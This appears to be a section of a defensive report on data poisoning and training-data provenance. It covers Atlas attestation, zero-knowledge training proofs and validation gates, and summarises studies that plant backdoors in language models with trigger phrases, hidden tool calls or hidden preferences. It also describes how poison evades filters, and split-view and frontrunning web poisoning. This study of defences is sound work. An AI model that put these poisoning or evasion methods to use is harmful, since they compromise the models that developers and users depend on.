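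### Trusted hardware in Atlas

Atlas, by Spoczynski and colleagues, is designed to reduce the need to trust the computers that run the pipeline. Each step runs inside a trusted execution environment, an area of a processor isolated from the rest of the machine. The hardware measures the software that starts there and can sign a report of the measurement. If an employee of the cloud provider replaced the data-cleaning program, the measurement would change and a verifier could reject the result.

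At each step, a small program called an attestation client hashes every input and output. It records what happened to the data and signs the record with a key generated inside the protected area. The record also includes the hashes of the inputs' attestations, which links the steps into a chain from data preparation to release. All the records go into a public log built as a Merkle tree.

Atlas can give each training cycle its own tree and include the root of the previous tree in the new one. The spam company would then have one tree a week. An auditor checking classifier 10 could start with the tree for its training cycle and go back only as far as necessary.

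The verifier first checks the signatures and compares the hashes with "golden values", the hashes of approved files and programs. It then checks that the recorded steps ran as expected on the expected system. Finally, it follows the chain back through earlier steps, as far as its own policy specifies.

Spoczynski and colleagues built a prototype of Atlas with Intel's TDX hardware, Kubeflow and a modified version of Sigstore's log. They tested it while fine-tuning two models: BERT, a language model, and BGE reranker, which puts search results in order. Atlas added less than 8% to training time, mostly from creating manifests. Storing earlier results and running checks in parallel reduced verification time by up to half.

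They call these measurements preliminary and give no detailed breakdown. Their security analysis is a written argument, not a test in which someone tried to tamper with the pipeline. The 8% figure is at least consistent with a study they cite, in which Chrapek and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 inside protected hardware with less than 10% overhead.

A more serious gap concerns graphics processors (GPUs), which perform most of the computation in training large models. Atlas protects data as it moves between the main processor and a GPU, but Spoczynski and colleagues acknowledge that hardware support for attesting the GPU itself was still a problem in 2025. An auditor could therefore have strong evidence about how a company prepared its data but weaker evidence about the training run.

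Users of Atlas also have to trust Intel or another chip maker, the operators of the log and the people who protect the signing keys. The design does not cover physical attacks on the hardware, although the threats it is meant to address include dishonest employees at a cloud provider, who may be among the few people with physical access to the machine.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. This could help the spam company, which can't hand its customers' mail to an auditor. It would also reduce the need to trust special hardware, because the auditor would check the proof instead.

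*ZKBoost* (2026), a study of such proofs for models made of decision trees, lists three properties that a proof of training should have. An honest developer can always produce a valid proof. Anyone who produces a valid proof must know a dataset and a model trained on it by the stated method. The proof reveals nothing else about the dataset or the model.

Proving that a model was trained as claimed is much harder than proving that it gave a certain answer. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), training takes far longer, often involves randomness, and needs a record of how the model changes along the way. The survey also describes ZkAudit, a system in which a developer first commits to the data and the model and proves that the model was trained on that data. Auditors can later ask for the results of chosen calculations without seeing the private data or model.

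*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models. Before training, a developer publishes the root of a Merkle tree that covers every example, its label and details such as its source and licence. The developer also publishes hashes of the starting model and the training rules. For each training step, the developer proves that the examples came from the tree and that the model changed as the rules require, apart from small rounding errors. A program combines these proofs into one.

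LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves the original model fixed and trains a small addition, keeps the calculation manageable. If W is one of the model's tables of numbers, LoRA replaces it with W + BA, where B and A are much thinner tables. A 4,096 by 4,096 table has about 16.8 million numbers. With a thickness, or rank, of 8, B and A together have 65,536, and the developer only needs to prove changes to those.

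Each step took 16.8 seconds to prove at rank 8 and 31.2 seconds at rank 16, with texts of up to 2,048 tokens. Proving 10,000 steps one at a time would take about 47 hours at rank 8 or 87 hours at rank 16, though several machines can share the work. The final proof was 4.1 megabytes, and a laptop could check it in 181 milliseconds. The models were slightly worse at predicting text than models trained without proofs, partly because the proof requires simplified arithmetic.

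The system can also enforce quotas. The spam company could prove, without revealing any examples, that no more than a tenth of them came from the forum. However, the proof relies on the source the company recorded for each example, so it would still be valid if an engineer had marked forum messages as vendor messages before building the tree.

These results need independent confirmation. Akgül and colleagues don't name the model they fine-tuned or give its size, so readers can't tell what size of model the times apply to. Some of their figures are also hard to reconcile. They describe one pass through 200,000 examples in batches of 64, which would take about 3,100 steps, but they report results for passes of 10,000 steps.

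Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) write in *zkLLMPoT* that proving every training step of a large language model in the straightforward way is impractical with current techniques. They cite an earlier system, Kaizen, which needed about 15 minutes per step for VGG-11, an image-recognition model. Their own method proves only how well a finished model performs on texts that an auditor chooses. Even with this narrower aim, the main calculations took 41 to 59 seconds to prove for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, on sequences of 512 tokens.

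Akgül and colleagues report shorter times even though their job is larger, since a training step includes both running the model and calculating how to change it. A very small model or much faster hardware might explain the difference. Liang and colleagues avoid most of the computation by leaving training out of the proof, so their method provides no evidence of which data a model was trained on.

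*ZKPROV* (2025) proves only that an answer came from a model trained on an authorised dataset. In a test with LLaMA-3.1-8B and only 800 training examples from a set of medical questions, it took about 0.84 seconds to produce a proof for one dataset. This might be useful to a hospital that had already decided which datasets to authorise.

### Authentic records of harmful data

Suppose the vendor's employee marks 200 fraudulent invoices as "not spam" on Monday, and the vendor signs the file on Tuesday. The signature is valid, and the file's hash matches the one in the public log. Trusted hardware confirms that the approved programs merged and cleaned the messages. A zero-knowledge proof could show that the classifier was trained on exactly this file. The classifier still lets the invoices through, even though every check succeeds.

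A valid signature shows who supplied data and that nobody has changed it since, but the data may have been harmful when the supplier signed it. The golden values in Atlas have the same weakness. If the company approves the vendor's file without noticing the false labels, the hash of that file becomes the golden value, and a corrected version would fail the check.

In their conclusion, Stokes and colleagues claim to mitigate only "one class" of poisoning, in which someone alters a dataset after its publisher has signed it. Spammers who write to the company's customers don't need to alter the dataset after it is signed, because the company itself collects their messages and signs them along with the rest of its 60,000.

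The company can make its signatures more informative by including the validation gate in the lineage graph. The graph would record the gate as an activity, like cleaning or training, with its own attestation listing the batch, schema version, thresholds, results and anyone who approved an override. An auditor could then see which checks a batch had passed before training, and whether anyone had checked that its labels were correct.

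## Can a validation gate stop poisoned data?

A lineage record can show an auditor that a batch of data passed every check. But engineers designed most of these checks to find accidental errors, so passing them may not rule out deliberate poisoning.

Accidental errors are often obvious, as when a faulty export program empties a column or an app bug disturbs forty fields on the same day. An attacker, however, can give every poisoned message a valid date, a normal length and a permitted label, and can keep the number of such messages small. A gate that checks only for unusual values and large shifts in the distribution will let these messages through.

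### The effect of 250 messages on a drift check

Suppose an attacker replaces 250 of the spam company's 100,000 messages. No category can gain or lose more than 250 messages, so the largest possible change in any category's share is:

250 / 100,000 = 0.0025

The company's drift threshold of 0.05 is 20 times as large. The attacker would have to replace at least 5,000 messages to reach it, and could avoid changing the spam share by replacing spam with other spam.

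Checking each source separately helps a little. If all 250 messages are in the forum's batch of 10,000, a share could change by as much as 0.025, which is half the threshold. In the company's own 60,000 messages, the change would be about 0.004 at most, and the spam share there changes by more than that in an ordinary week. A threshold low enough to catch the attack would stop the pipeline almost every time it ran.

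A fixed percentage threshold also allows more replaced messages as a dataset grows. A threshold of 0.05 allows almost 5,000 in a set of 100,000, and almost 5 million in a set of 100 million. This matters for language models because there is now good evidence that attackers sometimes don't need to poison a fixed percentage of the data, contrary to what researchers long assumed.

### The 250-document experiment

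*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents could plant a backdoor in models of very different sizes. The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for getting the most from a given amount of computing. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, and repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

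The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. The researchers measured the effect with perplexity, which is higher when text is harder for a language model to predict. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50, the point at which the text noticeably degrades.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, and the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training. It failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack worked on the largest model even though it had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

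Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in smaller experiments with other behaviours. They trained a partly trained model, Pythia, further to switch from English to German when it saw a trigger. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests when a trigger followed them. In the second case, increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. Factors other than the number of poisoned examples also mattered. When many poisoned examples fell into the same training batch, it took more of them in total to backdoor Pythia, perhaps because learning the behaviour requires a certain number of separate updates. Further training on clean text also slowly weakened the German backdoor.

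Souly and colleagues didn't test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, survives the later stages that turn a raw model into a safe assistant. They also left data filtering to future work, so their 250 poisoned documents did not go through a validation gate. Anthropic, which took part in the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviour in this experimental setup.

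Some later papers make the result sound stronger. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) lists it among studies whose backdoors survived later training, but Souly's team said they hadn't assessed that. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) is more careful, noting that the largest model tested was much smaller than today's leading models, and that making a model write gibberish doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach one to steal data.

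### Does the number or the share matter?

*SilentCall* (2026) comes closest to a replication, though it tests fine-tuning and a more complicated behaviour. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to make a hidden call to a software tool in response to a trigger. Across 161 training runs, they varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted a backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time.

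No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even though 750 examples made up 49% of the data in some runs. Success became common from about 1,000 examples. This supports the claim that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, but it also shows that 250 isn't a universal figure. Near the boundary, success depended on the random seed, and the training loss (the error that training tries to reduce) gave no warning. The attacker also couldn't use more poisoned data than clean data without making the model misbehave when the trigger was absent, which would make the attack easy to catch.

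Other attacks depend on the share of the training data that is poisoned. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) used fine-tuning data to give models a hidden preference for a person, country or religion. The attack worked about as well with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 as with 4,000 out of 10,000, which is 40% in both cases. Adding clean data would therefore weaken this attack, although it wouldn't have protected the models in the 250-document experiment.

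The share also matters when poison makes a model worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained matching language models with and without corrupted text. They measured Δ, the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, and found that it roughly followed a power law:

Δ ≈ C εᵃ

Here ε is the poisoned share of the training tokens, and C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. The trained models had values of a that weren't whole numbers, and in one version of a simplified model that Halder and colleagues solved exactly, a is always below 1. If the training objective changed smoothly with ε near a well-defined best solution, a would normally be 2. Cutting the poison to a hundredth of its level would then cut the damage to a ten-thousandth, whereas with an exponent of 0.5 it would cut the damage only to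 a tenth. A filter that removes most of the poison could therefore help much less than its detection rate suggests.

The spam company can't use these experiments to set a safe number of poisoned messages. A spam classifier is a different kind of model, and 250 messages are 0.25% of the company's training set, more than a thousand times the poisoned share of the largest language model's training data. The experiments do show that a company can't assume an attack is harmless just because it is too small to noticeably change a percentage.

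### Attacks that passed five filters

Researchers had already shown that attackers could get past filters designed to find poisoned data. The best-known demonstration, *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018), describes attacks on simple linear spam classifiers, which add up a weight for each word in a message. Five kinds of sanitization defence screened the data for anomalous examples before training. Some measured how far an example was from its nearest neighbours or from the average example with the same label. Another checked for examples that the model fitted unusually badly.

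The researchers chose poisoned examples that would do as much damage as possible while passing these filters. Adding 3% poisoned data raised the test error from 3% to 24% on a collection of Enron emails and from 12% to 29% on IMDB film reviews.

These figures are for a strong attacker who knew the training data. The attacks barely affected a third dataset, of handwritten ones and sevens, so the danger depends on the data as well as the filter. Older attacks that didn't try to evade the filters, including simple label flipping, were much less successful. The filters worked against those attacks, so testing only against them would have made the filters look better than they were.

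For the spam company, 3% would mean adding 3,000 messages to its 100,000. That could change a category's share of the data by at most 0.029, so the drift check would miss it. But a 24% error rate would be very hard to overlook when the company tested the new classifier on trustworthy messages, so a gate after training could still stop this attack.

### Detecting poison in training text

Language-model developers now have more capable filters, such as quality classifiers, which can work well when an attacker doesn't try to disguise the poisoned text. *Winter Soldier* (2025) describes a pretraining attack that didn't require the poisoned text to look natural, and an off-the-shelf quality classifier from NVIDIA marked all of that text as low quality.

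A detection rate means little without the false-positive rate, the share of clean documents that the same filter flags. A filter that removes everything has a perfect detection rate. Two recent studies make it possible to compare the rates:

| Filter and test material | Poison removed | Clean text removed |
|---|---|---|
| Quality classifier, Poison Fountain and web pages | 57.4% | 88.8% |
| Perplexity filter, general knowledge questions (MMLU) | 2.8% | At most 5% |
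| Perplexity filter, sentiment of tweets (TweetEval) | 0% | At most 5% |
| Perplexity filter, requests that models wrongly refuse (FalseReject) | 0% | At most 5% |

The first row comes from *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), which tested Poison Fountain, a supply of deliberately flawed text that opponents of AI offer to web crawlers. The paper scored this text with the classifier behind DCLM-baseline, a public collection of filtered web text. The classifier kept 42.6% of the poison but only 11.2% of real English pages from an unfiltered crawl, so filtering a mixture of the two would increase the share of poison. This is understandable, because much of the real web consists of menus, adverts and broken sentences, while a well-written paragraph can contain a false statement.

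The same study compared how often poisoned data from three published attacks and its clean counterpart survived filtering. The survival rates differed by at most 6.4 percentage points. Perplexity filtering removed slightly more of one poisoned set, film or product reviews with a rare word as the trigger, but the published web-text pipelines in the comparison don't include that filter.

The other three rows come from *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), which examines backdoors hidden in benchmarks and in the training data that people offer for improving benchmark scores. The perplexity filter failed because it flags unusually unpredictable text, and the poison was more predictable than the clean text. On the tweets, the poison's median perplexity was 59, compared with 233 for the clean examples. A second filter, which looked for examples that the model fitted badly, also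 failed because the model had learned the poisoned examples especially well.

The researchers acknowledge that poisoned examples tended to score low on both measures. A filter that removed low-scoring examples would probably have caught many of them, but engineers would have to know in advance which end of the scale to remove, and another attack might produce high scores. Removing both ends would discard more clean text.

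A reader may find nothing wrong with some poisoned data. In the attack by Draganov and colleagues, another model, instructed to love the target, wrote short answers to ordinary questions, and the researchers deleted every answer that seemed to refer to the target. They then tried 11 defences on the data. One gave a language model a full description of the attack and asked it to remove poisoned examples, and another had a model rewrite every answer. None consistently stopped the attack, although the team confirmed that two of their basic methods stopped standard attacks. They also trained a classifier on known poison to sort examples into clean text and four kinds of poison. It was right about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

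This is a demanding test because the fine-tuning sets were normally 100% poisoned. A defence that removed half the examples would leave a smaller set that was still entirely poisoned. In practice, an attacker would need to supply much of a company's fine-tuning data, so the company would be more likely to stop the attack by controlling who supplied the data than by reading it.

### The base-rate problem

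Suppose a developer has a far better detector than any in the table. It flags 99% of poisoned documents (its recall) and 0.1% of clean ones (its false-positive rate). The developer runs it on 100 million documents, 250 of which are poisoned.

The detector flags about 248 of the poisoned documents and misses two or three. It also flags 0.1% of the 99,999,750 clean documents, or about 100,000. Only about one flagged document in 400 is poisoned. In general, the share of flagged documents that are poisoned is:

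precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

Here r is the recall, f is the false-positive rate and π is the share of all documents that are poisoned. Because π is only 0.0000025, most flagged documents would be clean. For half of them to be poisoned, f would have to be about one in 400,000.

A person reading one document a minute would need nearly 1,700 hours to read the 100,000 false alarms. A large company could pay for that. But the same false-positive rate would produce 9.7 million false alarms in the Olmo researchers' filtered collection of 9.7 billion documents. Human readers might also fail to recognise poison that looked like an ordinary web page.

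The same detector would work much better for the spam company. With 250 poisoned messages among 100,000, it would flag about 248 of them and 100 clean ones, so about 71% of its alerts would be correct. One person could read all the flagged messages in a day. But the company doesn't have this detector, and it can't measure the recall of one it buys without examples of the attacks it will face.

For web text, a developer could reasonably delete everything the detector flags. Losing 0.1% of the clean documents would matter little, since the Olmo researchers discarded about 96% of their original documents for other reasons. Deletion can do harm if the false alarms fall mainly on one kind of text, but a developer can check for that. The base-rate problem therefore mostly affects human review and investigations that need to identify an attack, and automatic filtering can still be useful.

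*AI Integrity* (2026), a report on defending models against backdoors and secret loyalties, is more pessimistic. It argues that many filters detect poison well in controlled tests but remove too much clean data at scale. It also points out that an attacker can respond to a filter by supplying more poison. If 250 documents have to get through and the filter catches a fraction r, the attacker must supply:

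250 / (1 − r)

That is 25,000 documents at 99% recall and 250,000 at 99.9%. The report's estimate for the second amount is 287 million tokens, or 0.00029% of a very large training collection, based on an average of 1,150 tokens per document. The poisoned documents in the original experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, which would give 420 million, still a tiny share of the collection.

A filter with 99.9% recall would be very valuable if it kept that recall when attackers adapted to it. An attacker would have to place about 250,000 poisoned pages for 250 to get through. Even if that is a small fraction of the training data, placing 250,000 pages where a crawler will collect them takes much more work than placing 250. So many pages might also share wording, websites or publication dates, which other checks could detect.

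### What a gate can catch

A gate works well against crude label flipping. Suppose one of the labelling vendor's 20 readers falsifies all 1,500 of his labels, which make up 5% of the vendor's file. The spam company has a second reader check a random sample of 300 messages and stops the file if the two readings differ on more than six (2%). If the second reader spots every false label, the sample will contain about 15 of them on average, and the gate will stop the file about 99% of the time. But if the first reader falsifies only 250 labels, the sample will contain two or three on average, and the gate will stop the file only about 1% of the time.

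A larger sample or a separate check of each reader's work would help with the second case. The 250 false labels are less than 1% of the file but a sixth of that reader's messages. A sample of 50 messages from each reader would contain about eight of his false labels, which would stand out against the work of the other 19 readers. This check needs a record of who labelled each message.

Gates also work well against mass duplication. If a forum member posts the same fraudulent invoice 3,000 times, labeled "not spam", hashes can reduce the copies to one, and MinHash can find most of them even if the wording varies slightly. Limiting how many messages each member can contribute would help even if every message were worded differently, though an attacker could open more accounts.

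The gibberish documents from the 250-document experiment might also be filtered out by a web-text pipeline, since each contained a long run of random words or parts of words. But a developer can't rely on the pipeline to remove all poisoned text. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* cites a 2026 finding by Graf and colleagues that poisoned content can enter realistic web-crawl pipelines. It also cites Bouaziz and colleagues, who found that the trigger doesn't have to appear in the training text, in which case searching for a known trigger would find nothing.

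A validation gate can most easily stop malformed files and files from unapproved sources, because a program can reject both with little or no judgement about their content. Schema rules catch malformed files, and a list of approved suppliers, together with signatures, keeps out files from anyone else. An attacker then has to send poison through a source the company has already approved, such as mail from its customers.

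## Can lineage reveal poisoned data before release?

A poisoned message from an approved source can pass every check in a validation gate. A lineage record shows who supplied the message, which the gate can't determine from the message itself. If an attacker controls one source, most of the poisoned messages will come from it, and the company can test that source's messages as a group.

### Leaving out one source at a time

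In 2017, Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues at IBM Research proposed using lineage to find poisoned data. *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* assumes that an attacker can usually compromise only some of the sources. The team chooses one fact from the provenance record, such as the account or device that supplied each example, and groups the examples by that value.

The fact has to be hard to forge. A fraudster can lie about a credit card purchase, for example, but can't change which account the card company posts it to. For the spam company, the sender's address would be a poor choice because spammers forge it. The customer account that clicked "report spam" would be better, as would the name of the vendor's reader.

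The method also needs some trusted examples that the company has checked by hand. A program trains one model on all the untrusted data and another on the same data without one group, then tests both on the trusted examples. If the model trained without the group is more accurate, the program discards the group. It then repeats the comparison for the next group.

Suppose the spam company tests its classifier on 1,000 trusted messages. The classifier is 94% accurate when trained with the forum's 10,000 messages and 96% accurate without them. Losing a tenth of the training data would normally make a classifier slightly worse, so the improvement is a reason to suspect the forum's messages.

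This difference doesn't prove that anyone poisoned the forum. It is only 20 messages out of 1,000, and with 100 trusted messages it would be two, which could easily be luck. Forum members may also post unusual mail or label messages "spam" more freely than the company's customers do. The company might reasonably drop the forum in any of these cases, but it should look for an attacker only if someone reads the messages and finds signs of one.

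The 2017 version flagged a group if removing it improved accuracy at all. In *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments*, a follow-up about sensor networks, Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues added a calibration step. They repeatedly train with and without a group-sized sample from the trusted set and record the change in accuracy, to measure how much a clean group typically affects it. In their experiments, they ran 20 trials and flagged a group if removing it improved accuracy by more than the average change plus one standard deviation.

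If honest groups vary along a bell curve, that threshold will still flag about 16% of them, so the company would wrongly accuse about three of the vendor's 20 readers every week. It could raise the threshold, but it would then miss weaker attacks. Calibrating a test of the whole forum would also use up 10,000 trusted messages, while calibrating a test of one reader would use only 1,500.

### Testing without trusted data

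For companies that can't afford to check any data by hand, Baracaldo and colleagues split each group at random, putting half of its examples in the training set and half in the test set. When the program tests a group, it leaves that group out of both sets. Otherwise, it could judge a dishonest source partly by that source's own examples.

Baracaldo and colleagues show how poisoned test data can hide a harmful source, using a simple classifier that sorts numbers into two classths, where the correct boundary is at 0. One source supplies false examples that push the boundary up to 2.84. Removing them from the training set moves the boundary back to −0.20, close to the correct value. But some of the source's false examples are still in the test set, and the retrained classifier's answers don't match their labels, so its measured accuracy falls from 82% to 78%. This makes the source appear helpful.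 When the program removes those test examples too, accuracy instead rises from 82% to 93%, showing that the source is harmful.

Only the provenance record makes this possible, because without it nobody would know which test examples came from the source under suspicion.

### Results

Baracaldo and colleagues tested the method on support vector machines, an older type of classifier that finds the widest gap between two classes. In their simulation, every device supplied the same number of examples, and each device's examples were either all poisoned or all clean.

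One test used artificial data with 1,000 training examples from ten honest devices and two dishonest ones, and 200 of the examples were poisoned. The attack cut accuracy by about 20% without a defence. The method began to help at about 120 trusted examples, and with 280 it did almost as well as a perfect detector. The other test used handwritten fours and zeros, with 120 training examples and a stronger attack. The method helped with 90 trusted examples and levelled off near the perfect detector's performance at 150.

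It did better in both tests than a refined version of Nelson and colleagues' method, which judges examples one at a time. A hundred poisoned examples from the same device have a visible effect on a model together, even though each may barely affect it alone.

The results were less even when the team varied the number of dishonest devices. These are the average accuracies on the artificial data when each device supplied 50 examples:

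| Dishonest devices | No defence | Leaving out sources | Perfect detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.8% | 83.4% | 93.1% |
| 20% | 62.1% | 72.8% | 93.0% |
| 30% | 50.2% | 73.0% | 92.6% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 83.3% | 92.5% |
| 70% | 50.0% | 56.3% | 91.4% |

With two classes, 50% accuracy is no better than chance, so in several cases the method made a useless model useful. In the mildest case it made the model slightly worse than no defence, probably by excluding honest devices. The figure for 50% is higher than its neighbours for no obvious reason, which suggests the averages are noisy.

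The version without trusted data is weaker. In the follow-up, it improved the model only when less than 25% of the data was poisoned. Baracaldo and colleagues later write that it still helps at 25%, but their experiment shows no gain over using no defence at that level.

These tests make the method look promising for small classifiers, but they differ greatly from the spam company's situation. In the test with handwritten digits, the trusted set was usually as large as the training set, and a company with that much trusted data could train on it instead. Real sources also mix good and bad data. If one forum member in a hundred is an attacker, the other members' messages may do enough good to hide the attacker's harm. The company would then have to test members separately.

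### Backdoors leave accuracy unchanged

The 2017 method is designed to stop an attacker who wants to make the whole model less accurate. Someone planting a backdoor wants the model to stay accurate overall, because a classifier that makes obvious mistakes may never be released.

Suppose a forum member plants a clean-label backdoor with 250 harmless messages that contain an odd reference number. The company's comparison might look like this:

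| Test messages | Trained with the forum | Trained without the forum |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trusted messages | 96% correct | 96% correct |
| Spam containing the reference number | 5% correct | 96% correct |

The company would see only the first row. The second row exposes the forum at once, but the company can produce it only if its test messages contain the trigger, which the attacker has no reason to reveal. A larger trusted set wouldn't help, since ordinary mail doesn't contain the number.

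Testing can miss targeted poisoning for the same reason. If the attack affects only invoices from one invented haulage company, 1,000 ordinary test messages will probably include none of them.

Lineage could help the company guess possible triggers. A program could list phrases that appear often in one source and almost never elsewhere, add each phrase to known spam, and compare the classifiers again. A reference number found in 250 forum messages and nowhere else would rank high on the list, but so would the forum's standard footer and its moderators' names. The search would also miss a trigger that wasn't a fixed phrase, such as a writing style.

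*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018), by several members of the IBM team, proposes a separate method for backdoors. It groups all the training examples with one label by the internal signals they produce in the trained network, on the theory that the network classifies a poisoned example by its trigger and an ordinary one by its content. This needs no trusted data or record of sources. However, *SAGE* (2026), a study of cleaning poisoned datasets, warns that such methods tend to discard large amounts of clean data.

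### Poison spread over many sources

An attacker who knows that the company tests each source can use more sources. If 250 forum accounts each post one poisoned message, removing any one account has almost no effect on the classifier.

Even an account with hundreds of messages may be hard to judge in a large dataset. Baracaldo and colleagues suggest comparing models trained on small samples of the data. A program picks 10 to 20 groups at random, trains one model on them and another on the same groups plus the suspect account, and repeats this with different random choices. The suspect account makes up perhaps a twentieth of the second model's training data, so its effect is easier to see. An account that posted a single message would still have no measurable effect.

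Grouping by a different fact might work better. If the 250 accounts all opened on the same day or posted from the same network, the company could group them and leave them out together. Baracaldo and colleagues mention firmware version and location as alternatives to the individual device, and suggest combining several facts. The company has to guess which fact the attacker's accounts have in common, and each extra guess requires more training.

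False data from two sources can also mask each other. The follow-up uses the same classifier, whose correct boundary is at 0, and adds false examples from two devices, A and B. A's examples are at 5 and B's are at 2.5, and together they push the boundary to 4.54. When the program leaves out A, the boundary moves back towards 0, and the model's predictions begin to conflict with B's false examples in the test set. Its measured accuracy falls from 89% to 78%, so A's data looks legitimate. With slightly different examples, B's data could make a device with correct data look like a source of poisoned data.

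In the team's simulation, B is still detectable because its own examples look like ordinary poison. Once B is removed, A loses its protection, so the team recommends checking every source again whenever the program flags one. This works only if at least one of the partners is detectable, and it requires much more training.

### Compromised trusted sources

The main version of the method does not check the trusted examples for poisoning. If an attacker adds poisoned data to them, the comparison can miss a poisoned source or flag a clean one.

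Very little poisoned data may be enough to defeat a detector that relies on a trusted set. *SAGE* describes a detector that compares images with a set of 100 verified clean ones. With a single poisoned image in that set, the detector performed worse than random guessing. This was a different kind of detector, so the spam company may not see exactly the same result, but a small trusted set is clearly a valuable target for attackers.

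Verifying more examples is expensive. According to *SAGE*, defences that depend on verified examples need between 100 examples and 20% of the training data. De-Pois, one of the most demanding, uses 10,000 verified images by default with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Its accuracy falls from about 0.9 to 0.7 as the verified share shrinks towards 0.5%.

The spam company should test messages from its own mail system as well as those from the vendor and the forum, because any spammer can write to its customers. It should have two employees label a random sample from all three batches, keep the sample away from the training programs, and replace part of it every month. An employee could still be dishonest, but an outsider would find it much harder to influence the labels.

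### The cost of retraining

The number of models to train depends on the number of groups. Suppose one training run takes ten minutes. To test three batches, the company trains four models in 40 minutes, one on all the data and three that each leave out a different batch. Nelson and colleagues' method needs at least one run for each of the 100,000 messages, which would take nearly two years on the same machine.

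Dividing the data into smaller groups increases the computing time again. If the company tests 20 readers and 1,000 forum members separately, it needs 1,021 models and about 170 hours, slightly longer than the week between releases. It could share the work among several machines, because most of the runs don't depend on one another. But if it retests all the sources each time it flags one, the number of runs can grow with the square of the number of sources. For 1,020 sources, that is about a million runs, or 20 years of computing on one machine.

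Baracaldo and colleagues suggest reducing this by first testing the sources whose examples lie closest to the model's decision boundary, since colluding sources need to put their examples there.

None of this is practical for the developer of a large language model, who may be able to afford only one full training run. Such a developer could compare small models instead, as the Olmo researchers did when they tested candidate datasets. This can find data that makes models worse in general, but it too misses backdoors.

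### Web pages that change

Leaving out one source at a time is also impractical when the sources are millions of websites. For web data, the most useful lineage record may be a hash of each page's content at the time it was added to the dataset.

The best-known study of this problem, *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023), examined ten image datasets that consist of lists of web addresses, most of them with captions. The security agencies' 2025 guidance repeats the study's warnings about expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots.

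The researchers found that an attacker could have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M for $60 a year. That is about 40,000 of the roughly 400 million images listed in LAION-400M. Older datasets were more exposed because more of their domains had expired. About 6.5% of the images in PubFig, a collection of celebrity faces from 2010, were on expired domains, compared with 0.7% for LAION-400M. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000.

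An attacker who buys a domain can replace the image but not the caption in the list. To test whether replacing images was enough, the researchers replaced 1,000 in their own copy of LAION-400M, choosing ones whose captions already suited the attack, and trained a model on it. The replaced images were only 0.00025% of the dataset, but the model mislabeled a chosen picture in 60% of attempts. In a similar test, they made a safety filter flag a chosen picture as sexual or otherwise unsuitable more than 90% of the time.

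The researchers also bought six expired domains from each dataset and recorded who requested the missing images. They counted more than 800 downloads that a real attacker could have poisoned, but found no evidence that anyone had carried out such an attack. The one suspicious domain in an older dataset belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements.

### What hashes can and can't expose

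A hash exposes this kind of split-view poisoning because the attacker replaces the image after the maintainer has indexed it. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six of the datasets added SHA-256 hashes of their images: CC3M, CC12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests they recorded. But three large datasets released after the study first appeared, including Falcon RefinedWeb, had no hashes.

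Publishing hashes helps only if someone checks them. Two of the older face datasets already had hashes, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset could verify them.

Checking hashes can also reject harmless images, because websites often resize or recompress their pictures. Of the 3.3 million images in CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would have discarded 62% of the surviving images, nearly all of them probably harmless. A perceptual hash, which stays the same when a picture changes only slightly, would keep more of them, but attackers can design a poisoned picture to have the same perceptual hash as the original.

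Hashes don't expose frontrunning, because the snapshot already contains the bad edit when the maintainer computes its hash. Wikipedia was a good target because it published its snapshots on a fixed schedule and copied its articles in a known order. Carlini and colleagues could predict, to within about 30 minutes, when it would copy most articles. Editors usually remove vandalism quickly, but about 32% of removals took more than an hour. The researchers combined these figures to get the 6.5% estimate for English Wikipedia that the security agencies cite. The median for about 35 other languages was 8.2%, and the highest was 25.3%. The researchers made no edits, and they acknowledge that Wikipedia would probably block anyone who tried this on such a scale.

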